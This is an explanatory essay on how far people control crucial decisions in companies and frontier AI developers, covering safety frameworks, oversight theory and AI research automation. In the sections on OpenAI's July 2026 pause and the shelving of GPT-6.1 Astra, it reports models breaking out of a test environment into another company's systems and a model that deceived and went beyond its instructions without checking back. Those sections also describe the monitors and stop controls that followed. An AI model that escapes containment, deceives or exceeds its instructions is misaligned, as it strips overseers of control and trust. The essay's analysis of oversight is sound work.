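# Human Control of Crucial Decisions in AI Firms and Other Companies

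## What does it mean for a person to control a company's decision?

Human control of a company's decisions means that people in the company determine what it does, even when machines help them. Until recently this hardly needed saying, because people weighed the options themselves and used computers for figures. AI systems now screen applicants, draft contracts, summarize evidence, recommend actions and carry them out, and in some offices the manager only approves the result. These companies usually say that a person still makes the important decisions. Outsiders find this claim hard to assess, because a recorded approval looks the same whether the manager studied the matter for a week or just clicked a button.

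The best-known rule on the subject is that a computer "must never make a management decision" because it "can never be held accountable". It comes from a page that circulates online as part of a 1979 IBM training manual, and *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), an article on IBM's website, quotes it with that attribution. According to *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025), Jonty Wareing learned from corresponding with IBM's archives that somebody found the page among their father's work papers, a flood later destroyed it, and the archives could not locate a copy. The rule concerns blame, so a company can satisfy it by putting a name on a form, even if the person named had no influence on the outcome.

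### Crucial decisions

A crucial decision is one that is hard or impossible to reverse, or that puts many people at risk. Firms that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, face several. Starting a large training run commits a lot of money and computing power to a model whose abilities nobody fully knows in advance. Internal deployment, which means using a model in the developer's own work, often comes before any public release and can expose the firm's code and systems to the model's errors. Release extends the risk to everyone else, and if the firm publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), it cannot undo that. Whether to pause is also a crucial decision, since the firm could lose its lead by pausing or endanger outsiders by continuing. Another is what to let AI agents do without asking. An AI agent is a system that pursues a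 goal through many steps, using tools such as code, files and web services, so a single permission may apply to thousands of its later actions.

At other companies, crucial decisions include buying a rival, dismissing staff, refusing credit, denying an insurance claim for medical treatment, and keeping a plant running after a safety warning. Some of these look small individually. A single refused loan matters mainly to the applicant, but choosing the scoring method behind a million refusals is a crucial decision, and the company may have made it through a software update.

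The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes between a machine making a decision and a machine applying a rule. Under its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (updated March 2026), a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept has made the decision itself, and its system merely applies it. But if a lettings platform's system weighs a person's rental history, payments and behaviour and then blocks the lease, the system has made a judgement about that person that no employee made.

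### From proposal to review

Most large decisions pass through six stages, and AI can enter at each. The purchase of a rival company shows how.

| Stage | What people do | What an AI system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Put a target forward | Screen thousands of firms and produce a shortlist |
| Analysis | Study accounts, contracts and legal risks | Read the documents and condense them |
| Recommendation | Advise buying, at a price | Draft the advice, or argue against it on request |
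| Approval | Say yes or no | Approve, if the company permits it |
| Execution | Complete the purchase | Send documents, make payments, move data |
| Review | Compare results with the forecast | Compile the comparison and flag problems |

Sign-off, a named person's recorded approval without which a decision may not take effect, is one row of the table. A company can therefore have people give every sign-off and still automate most of the steps before and after it. For this reason, *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats authority as specific to each action, so an actor may have permission to propose, recommend or execute but not to approve, redirect or stop.

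Companies divide approval work between people and AI systems in three ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under full automation, nobody examines individual cases. *Four arrangements, one name*, a blog post by the software vendor Prove AI, takes similar definitions from a 2026 survey of AI in finance by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. It adds that banks may be using the label "human in the loop" for quite different arrangements.

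Some software for AI agents has human sign-off built in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes platforms on which an agent must pause before a consequential action, present the case to a person, and resume only after the person makes an explicit, recorded decision. In Amazon's version, the user can either confirm the action as proposed or take back control and change the action's parameters before it runs. The second option lets the user do more than say yes or no.

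### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what the organisation decides. They noted that shareholders formally control a board, but top executives may dominate it. Those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. Rubber-stamping a project means approving it without an examination that could have led to refusal.

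Their model has a manager, who holds the right to decide, and a subordinate, who looks for projects and recommends one. The manager's best project would earn a profit *B*. By investigating, she learns the value of every project with probability *E*, at a cost *g(E)* that climbs ever more steeply. The subordinate learns them with probability *e*. His favourite project earns her, on average, a fraction *α* of *B*, so *α* measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

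*EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)*.

The first term covers cases in which the superior is informed and chooses for herself. The second covers cases in which only her subordinate is informed. She then accepts his proposal because, on average, it is better than doing nothing and she has no way to find a better one. In those cases he has real authority, though she still has the right to decide.

The manager investigates until the benefit of a little more effort, *(1 − αe)B*, equals the added burden. That benefit shrinks as her subordinate becomes better informed and more trustworthy. If an AI system replaces him, always has a proposal ready, and earns 70% of the best available profit on average with its proposals, full knowledge could gain the manager the other 30%. At 95%, it could gain her only 5%, so a sensible manager checks less. Good AI thus weakens human control even when nobody is lazy. Aghion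 and Tirole found that a manager also checks each one's proposals less when she has many subordinates, and checks a decision less when it is urgent.

The model assumes that accepting an unexamined proposal is better on average than doing nothing, which deserves suspicion when decisions are crucial. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider what happens if some project would cause a loss. An uninformed manager can then withhold approval until the subordinate shows her evidence that rules out the bad project. This works only if the evidence is what they call hard information, which she can verify. A reassuring sentence in a summary is not enough, because it is soft information and therefore only a suggestion.

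Their model also explains why watching is a poor substitute for sign-off in such cases. A supervisor who lets work start and can stop it later will step in only when the mistake would do more harm than reversing it. Canceling a supplier order may take only a phone call, but crucial decisions are hard to reverse almost by definition, so a human on the loop may see the mistake and still have no reasonable way to undo it.

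*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to AI. Companies use AI systems to sort incoming cases, generate options, summarise material and test arguments. A system that determines which options managers see and how the trade-offs are presented can gain real authority, even though managers still give final approval. In the purchase of the rival, suppose an AI system condenses 4,000 documents into two pages and offers three bids at different prices. The chief executive may reject all three. But if the summary omits a lawsuit, or the options don't include walking away, she is choosing within limits that she did not set and may not notice.

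Some of those limits come from outside the company. Vendors train their models towards values such as safety and honesty, and customers cannot undo that training. Park compared versions of an open-weight model before and after such training, and the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when legitimate circumstances changed. Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving up control is that a human subordinate works harder when the boss cannot overrule him. Software's effort does not depend on morale, so a company that hands decisions to AI needs another justification, such as speed or accuracy.

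Recruitment at some British employers shows how a person can have formal authority over a decision without real authority. Most of the employers that the ICO, the British regulator, examined for *Meaningful human involvement* believed their recruitment software only supported decisions, but the evidence pointed to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. In its case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score, but she studies the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. She has real authority over the greens but almost none over the reds, although her job gives her formal authority over both.

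### What effective oversight requires

The right to refuse may not be enough to give a person control. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person achieves this only under four conditions.

- *Causal power*: the person can change the system's behaviour or its effects. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
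- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- *Self-control*: the person can choose an action and follow through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that any normal mind would wander.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk, and no conflicting interest outweighs that wish.

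All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the stakes. According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three together amount to moral responsibility. A manager who lacks them can still be the accountable human required by the IBM maxim, but she is blamed for something she could not control.

A company can check two practical requirements, enough time and the freedom to refuse, without assessing anyone's state of mind. Sterz and colleagues count time pressure among the things that damage a reviewer's knowledge and, in extreme cases, their power. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, holds that reviewers can exercise their judgement only if they do not fear consequences for overriding the system. It cites Poland's job centres, where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories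 of support between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had the authority to change a category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above.

### Two hundred contracts in a day

Suppose a purchasing manager at a manufacturer must approve or reject 200 supplier contracts in a day. An AI agent has compared the bids, drafted the terms and written a paragraph on each contract, and she decides by pressing one of two buttons. If she works eight hours without a break, she has two minutes and 24 seconds per contract.

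Her causal power depends on what the reject button does. If it sends the contract to a colleague who renegotiates, she has some. If the agent rewords the draft and resubmits it an hour later, or the supplier has already started shipping, the button is close to a pseudo-option. Her access to the facts is worse. The paragraph gives the price and delivery date, but the clause that automatically renews the contract for five years is on page 14. She could open the full text, but she would not have time to read it.

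A person who approves AI agents' purchases all day will probably lose the self-control that careful review requires some time in the afternoon. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the point at which agents produce more than people can review "oversight saturation", and describes how repeated requests for approval weaken scrutiny until review becomes a reflex. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, also weakens scrutiny. Even if the approver is entirely conscientious, she may earn a bonus for fast purchasing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that people not give approvals they benefit from.

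Her control also depends largely on time. If a proper reading takes half an hour, she can read 16 contracts a day, or 8% of the pile. Her freedom to refuse depends on what follows a refusal. If each one requires a written justification and holds up a production line, she will learn to refuse sparingly. Two minutes may be enough for a repeat order of printer paper, but it is far too little for a contract with the only supplier of a brake part. If the agent also decides which contracts to mark as routine, it has real authority over which 16 she reads properly.

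Suppose an employee must approve or refuse 200 contracts from an AI in one day, and she refuses two. This 1% refusal rate does not show whether the AI is good or whether she checked its work. She might have read only 16 contracts, chosen at random, and approved the rest unread. If 25 of the 200 had a serious fault and she caught every fault in the ones she read, she would on average refuse two faulty contracts and approve the other 23. Reviewers at a second company would have the same refusal rate if they read all 200 contracts, found that only two were faulty, and refused both.

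A low rejection rate can be a sign of strong control. Aghion and Tirole warned against simply counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates, because a subordinate who expects a refusal doesn't submit the project. Similarly, if engineers adjust an AI system after each rejection, its drafts may come to meet the manager's standards, leaving the manager little to reject. A high rate is no more reliable as a sign of control, because a person can reject every tenth contract without reading any of them.

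The pattern of refusals over time is more informative. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests measuring whether reviewers disagree with the agent less as they tire. If contracts arrive in random order and a manager refuses one in 20 before lunch and none after it, differences between the contracts probably don't explain the change. Someone still has to determine how many of the approved cases were wrong. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit cited by the EDPS found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The system could be accurate, or officers could have stopped questioning a poor one. Distinguishing between these explanations requires checking how officers acted in the cases where VioGén was wrong.

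## Who decides whether a frontier model is trained, used and released?

At OpenAI the chief executive has the final say over releasing a model, and at Anthropic executives can make most such decisions without the board's approval. Both companies set out their procedures in a safety framework, a set of published rules on which risks the developer tests for, what safeguards they trigger and who decides. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had adopted something similar by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that the shared features of these documents include conditions for halting development and some form of oversight.

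OpenAI claims in *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about how much AI now contributes to its research, that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". The frameworks show who has the right to make these decisions. They are most specific about release, less specific about use inside the company, and least specific about the decision to start training.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

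OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. In each, a model can reach a High level if it significantly increases an existing danger, or a Critical level if it creates an unprecedented one. OpenAI counts only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

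A release goes through six steps.

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments, reads the report and judges whether the model has reached a High or Critical level. It can ask for deeper work first, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model.
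3. For a model that has reached one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could come about, what protects against it and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger protections or a different kind of release.
5. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
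6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

If the advisers and the chief executive disagree, the chief executive's decision stands unless the board intervenes. The framework explicitly allows the leadership to decide without the group's participation, so the advisers cannot block a release by delaying their advice. The leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles disputes within the group. An adviser who wants another term has some reason to be selective about raising objections, and the group is instructed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

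The advisers may still have considerable real authority. They read both reports, while a busy chief executive may know little beyond their recommendation. Aghion and Tirole modelled this situation. OpenAI also records the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation on capability levels. A chief executive who overruled a clear warning might therefore have to explain the decision to staff.

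The board is like a human on the loop, since the company doesn't wait for its approval before releasing a model. The directors could later order the company to withdraw a model it hosts, but they could not undo harm that users had already caused with it.

### Anthropic's reports and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026, but its present design dates from version 3.0, which took effect in February. The earlier policy required specific safeguards at each level of capability, and Anthropic implied that it would pause if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped that implied promise for competitive reasons. The policy now relies mainly on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic uses the report to assess the overall danger from its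 models and explain why it continues to develop and deploy them.

Under version 2.2 of the policy, in force until February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance, jointly made the final judgment on a model's capabilities and safeguards. If they decided to deploy the model, they told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board, before going ahead. Under version 3.0, the officer still oversees compliance. This version requires approval from the board and the Trust in one special case, which depends on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already create.

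If a new model could help somebody make a chemical weapon, but a rival's product already gave the same help, Anthropic might argue that releasing its model would change little. Williams and Freund explain that if the decision to proceed rests partly on such an argument, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The rule does not apply if management concludes instead that the risk is low in itself, so the need for approval depends partly on how management chooses to justify its decision. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could require the board's sign-off for every model above a certain capability, which they considered a fairly easy way to increase accountability.

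The Trust has since gained other powers. According to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (2026), version 3.2 in April let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It also required the company to brief the trustees regularly. These changes improve what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, since the trustees depend less on management's account. However, a critical review stops a release only if someone with the power to stop it is persuaded.

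Employees who disagree can report a suspected violation anonymously, and those with regular clearance can read the Risk Reports without redactions. An outside party checks once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. These measures make a breach harder to hide, but they do not let a dissenting researcher veto a decision that complies with the policy.

Much also depends on who interprets the tests. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it admitted that capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. In those cases Anthropic applied the stricter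 safeguards as a precaution. The company's own people made that judgement, and they could have argued for the opposite from the same results.

The same difficulty arose over AI research. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of fully doing the job of an entry-level remote researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a single, much higher one, which AI would meet by compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the old threshold, so the change did not let it escape scrutiny. But it did drop a commitment to make an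 affirmative case, at the old threshold, that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and Zhipu

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" can be generally released only after a governance body inside Google finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a written argument that the company's protections have made the risk acceptable. The February 2025 version listed three internal councils as examples of bodies that might approve the company's response to a dangerous capability, but did not specify which one decides. Outsiders can therefore tell that a committee must agree, but not who would settle a dispute between the model's developers and its safety staff.

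Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, specialists reviewed a model's remaining risk, and the company's leadership then decided whether to release it. If a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the danger, the framework required the company to stop developing it.

SpaceXAI's rules date back to August 2025, when the maker of the Grok models was called xAI and published its *Risk Management Framework*. The framework relied more on numerical thresholds than on committees. One condition for deployment was that the model lie in fewer than half of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. A fixed threshold leaves less room for argument at release, but someone at the company still had to decide where to set it.

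The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, joined an international pledge in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework. It had not published one by the February 2025 deadline. Its executives may have had careful internal procedures, but outsiders had no published approval rule to check their decisions against.

### Use inside the company, and the start of training

When a company uses a model internally, the model's own actions pose a greater risk than malicious customers do, and those actions may include helping to train its successors.

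OpenAI's framework applies to important agents that the company uses only internally if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems, and the Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. A model with High cyber abilities needs protections against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. The framework requires less for AI self-improvement, although this danger arises mainly inside the company. A model reaches the High level for self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At that level the framework specifically requires security controls, but no separate sign-off before researchers begin using the model.

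OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company meets California's and the European Union's legal requirements, but it does not fill this gap. It applies to OpenAI's released models and, only "in some cases", to internal models that might get around human oversight. Anthropic's Risk Reports also cover internal models, but only those that the company determines pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Management thus decides both whether a model is dangerous and whether the reporting rule applies to it. Williams and Freund still counted this coverage as progress, because a model can do harm before its release and no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

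The decision to start a large training run gets even less attention. OpenAI's framework has no general approval step for it. The company tests a model partway through development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage. Nobody is obliged to consider stopping until a model reaches or comes close to the Critical level. At that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

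The frameworks don't cover some dangers. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in 2025 and handles it through other policies, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks in version 3.0 without explaining why, though Williams and Freund suspect it had come to consider them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If no new model is involved, the people who approve releases may also never see a decision to let AI agents do more without asking.

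### Changing the rules

Each company can change its own framework. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the usual process, ending with the chief executive. OpenAI's lawyers oversee updates to its legal framework, and the company presents important ones to the board's safety committee. It publishes its reasons within 30 days of the update, so the public may learn of a change only after it has taken effect.

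Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Many of the changes were small, and some, such as the Trust's new powers, tightened oversight. But letting a company amend its own policy is awkward, because a company that relaxes a rule after breaking it is judging its own conduct, even if its reasons are honest. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit in its policy. It then extended the limit to six months and gave a sensible reason, that this would avoid rushed and poorer testing.

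The two firms also differ on the board's role when a competitor takes fewer precautions. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI's framework does not require the board to approve the change in advance, whereas Anthropic's board and Trust must approve a Risk Report that relies on marginal risk.

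Williams and Freund defend some of this flexibility. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have carried out its implied promise to pause, and they prefer an openly revised policy to a strict one that a company would abandon under pressure. I think their argument is right about honesty but doesn't solve the problem of control. A framework can bind a product manager who wants to ship quickly, but it binds the chief executive far less if the chief executive can approve a new version of it.

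### The pause of July and August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's response shows what people at a frontier developer can stop once they decide to. According to OpenAI, on July 20 it temporarily shut down the service that runs code during training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. Some other research continued. Until August 6, most of the computing used for such experiments by Astra-class models, OpenAI's newest family, went to testing the new security measures.

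OpenAI's August 18 post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reported that the company was moving resources towards safety. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, people had causal power, and for a time the company was willing to use it even though this set back its research.

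However, they used it only after the breach. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models already appeared to have passed a risk level described in OpenAI's published rules. If they were right, the stop button worked, but the testing that should have prompted someone to press it came too late. OpenAI also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

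In OpenAI's new monitoring, automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the work. Pausing when unsure is a good rule when the people on call are tired or under pressure to continue. But they see only the cases that the AI systems select, so these systems have considerable real authority over what gets stopped.

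By November the controls were faster. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a system that automatically stops a training job if it detects that the model has reached the internet. When a person orders a research job to stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. This removes much of the mechanical obstacle to stopping, but someone still has to know enough to give the order and want to give it.

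### Where the computing power went

On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities, and restricted it to more secure research environments. The following week, the computing allotted to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages have different bases. Together they imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing in the training work that OpenAI analysed. For every 100 units of computing used before, Astra-class models went from roughly 26 to 11 and the other models from 74 to 87, so the total fell by only about 2%.

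OpenAI concluded that researchers will find other uses for computing power when new controls arrive. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* interprets the same figures as a measure of what a safety restriction achieves, even inside a company that wanted it to work. The two interpretations are compatible. The restriction was meant to keep Astra, a possibly dangerous model, out of weakly protected systems. Astra's computing fell by more than half, which suggests that the restriction had real force, but it did not limit the company's total training, which OpenAI barely reduced. Moving computing to other models was fairly harmless if they were much weaker than Astra, but if they were catching up with it, OpenAI had mostly moved the safety problem to those models.

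The episode also tested the framework's strictest rule, which required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical-level model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI reduced its work on Astra but continued it under the new restrictions. One could argue that the evidence was preliminary, or that the restricted environments were themselves the required safeguards. Still, on August 18 the company described revising its framework as future work. Sixteen days later, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records, it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, with significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI's own staff judged those protections sufficient, and the company wanted to sell the model.

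Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the August slowdown may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI said at the time that it would eventually release Astra, so the pause shows that people could delay a model and change the conditions of its release, but it is weaker evidence that they would have cancelled it.

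### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called the decision a delay and attributed it to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers.

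This is better evidence of human control than the July pause. The company's own staff raised the objection, no public disaster forced the decision about this model, and the planned launch did not go ahead. The objection was also about the model's behaviour. A company that checked only whether a model had reached a High or Critical capability level could have missed the problem, since a deceptive model may be no better at cyberattacks than an honest one.

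This case does not show how the formal process would handle a serious disagreement. The same press statement could have followed whether the chief executive readily accepted the advisers' recommendation or resisted until somebody threatened to go to the board. A release that the advisers oppose and the chief executive badly wants would be a harder test, especially when a competitor is about to launch something better. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra on the market by then, so it gave up less by withholding the successor than it would have by withholding its only leading model.

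The government also influenced the outcome. In June, the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer because of security concerns, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The announcement about GPT-6.1 came a day before AI executives were due to meet the president. That timing makes it hard to attribute the result to the company's internal rules alone, though it doesn't prove that politics decided the matter.

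A company that cancels a launch can still run the model for its own researchers. That decision falls under the weaker rules for internal deployment, although Jain said that OpenAI wanted development to be safe both inside the company and when it ships a model to users.

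## How much of AI development do people still direct and check?

Before a chief executive decides whether to release a model, researchers and AI agents have made thousands of smaller choices about its data, code and tests. Those choices shape the model and the reports the chief executive reads. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people still choose most of the goals, but AI agents do a fast-growing share of the work. At Anthropic, other AI systems screen nearly everything the agents do.

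### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research and development (R&D) as the extent to which people understand the work and use that understanding to control it, for instance by reviewing an agent's code for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. A company with plenty of capacity for oversight (experts, their time and their tools) may still have a gap, because checking costs money or because nobody bothers to do it.

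Automation can make AI development easier to oversee. Agents that write code and run experiments give researchers more time to check results. They also leave detailed logs, which are easier to audit than an engineer's memory, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. AI tools may do some of the checking better or more cheaply than people, and if agents make fewer mistakes than people do, reviewers will have fewer to catch.

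Automation can also widen the gap. Agents work faster, so they produce more code and more experiments to review. They may also make more frequent errors, or errors that are harder to notice. A company may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work. Faster progress also raises the stakes, since a decision to build the next model could lead to a bigger jump in ability than it would today. Chan and colleagues add that researchers may not use the time agents save for oversight. They can spend it on making models more capable, which increases the need for oversight.

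Suppose a team makes 100 changes to its code each week and properly checks 80 of them. AI agents then raise its output to 400 changes and free enough time for the team to check 200. Its manager could truthfully tell the board that human review was at a record high, even though the number of unchecked changes had risen from 20 to 200 a week.

Of the measures Chan and colleagues propose, a survey of how staff use AI in high-stakes decisions is the most relevant to crucial decisions. They consider it one of the easier measures for a company to start with. They suggest that outside groups design the questions and that governments collect the answers confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. They would be most worried by a rise in AI's role in these decisions if defects in AI-generated work were rising too.

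Surveying people can uncover influence on decisions that usage logs don't show. If a research director asks a model which of three training methods to scale up and follows its advice, the log contains one short conversation and the decision record names only the director. A survey could reveal the model's influence if the director noticed it and was willing to admit it. The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026 mostly measure tasks, running time and text, so they are better at showing who does the work than who influences the decisions.

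### The 26% of work that Claude leads

Anthropic published its figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and plans to publish them regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The figures use a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the task without human involvement. At AL3 a person and the AI collaborate, and at AL4 the AI leads.

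In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated with people on roughly another two-thirds, so it led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work in total. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

Here, Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it "end to end from a high-level ask" while a person supervises it, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) object in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that this definition does not require the person to understand the output. An engineer who reads every line and one who checks only that the program runs would both count as supervising. Both have formal authority over the program, but the second has left most of the real authority over how it works to Claude.

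IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of which were at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation.

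A separate grader can catch a careless mistake by the first model, but here Claude rated Claude, and two models from the same family may share a bias. Both also depend on written records. If an engineer worked out an approach while walking to the office and then typed one sentence to an agent, the records would show a brief request followed by hours of work by Claude. According to 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's post, outside verification would need a method that companies share and a third party or another company's model to check the grader.

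The rise since February is more convincing than the exact level. A biased grader could turn 15% into 26%, but it probably couldn't make a flat trend look like a rise from under 1% if Anthropic used the same method for both months. The percentage doesn't show which tasks people kept. If people still choose what to train and how to test it, Claude could lead far more than 26% of the work without making many of the crucial decisions.

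### Three agent-workdays for every human one

OpenAI found that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August, whereas before June its agents had run for less time in total than its staff worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this amounts to 24.8 hours of agents' running time for each eight-hour human day, including the time of agents that work in parallel and the subagents they start. The figure does not mean that AI did three times as much research as people, because an agent that spends six hours on a hopeless idea adds as much to the total as one that finds an important bug in the same time.

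Running time is a useful measure for oversight. A researcher with 24.8 agent-hours to supervise in a day has about 19 minutes of her own time for each agent-hour, even if she does nothing else. Heavy users have less time for each. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI computing a day at the prices it charges customers, while the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth.

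OpenAI also sorted its agents' text by type of research work, using categories from Epoch AI that range from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. The amount of text grew in every category between January and August. High-level planning remained a very small share of the total, which fits the company's claim that people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

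This evidence is weaker than it looks, because advice takes fewer words than code. An agent might use 50 words to recommend replacing a project, and another agent might then write 50,000 words of code for the replacement. Planning would account for only 0.1% of the text, even though the recommendation determined what the second agent worked on. Agents also influence plans by analysing experiments, which OpenAI counts separately from planning.

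The intervention figures are clearer evidence that people direct the work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and counted only tasks whose real outcome it could determine. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, so agents still needed a good deal of steering on work of this length. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that an intervention can be anything from a researcher spotting a flawed assumption to a researcher pasting in an error message and asking for another attempt. They still consider the intervention rate the closest either company's figures come to measuring understanding.

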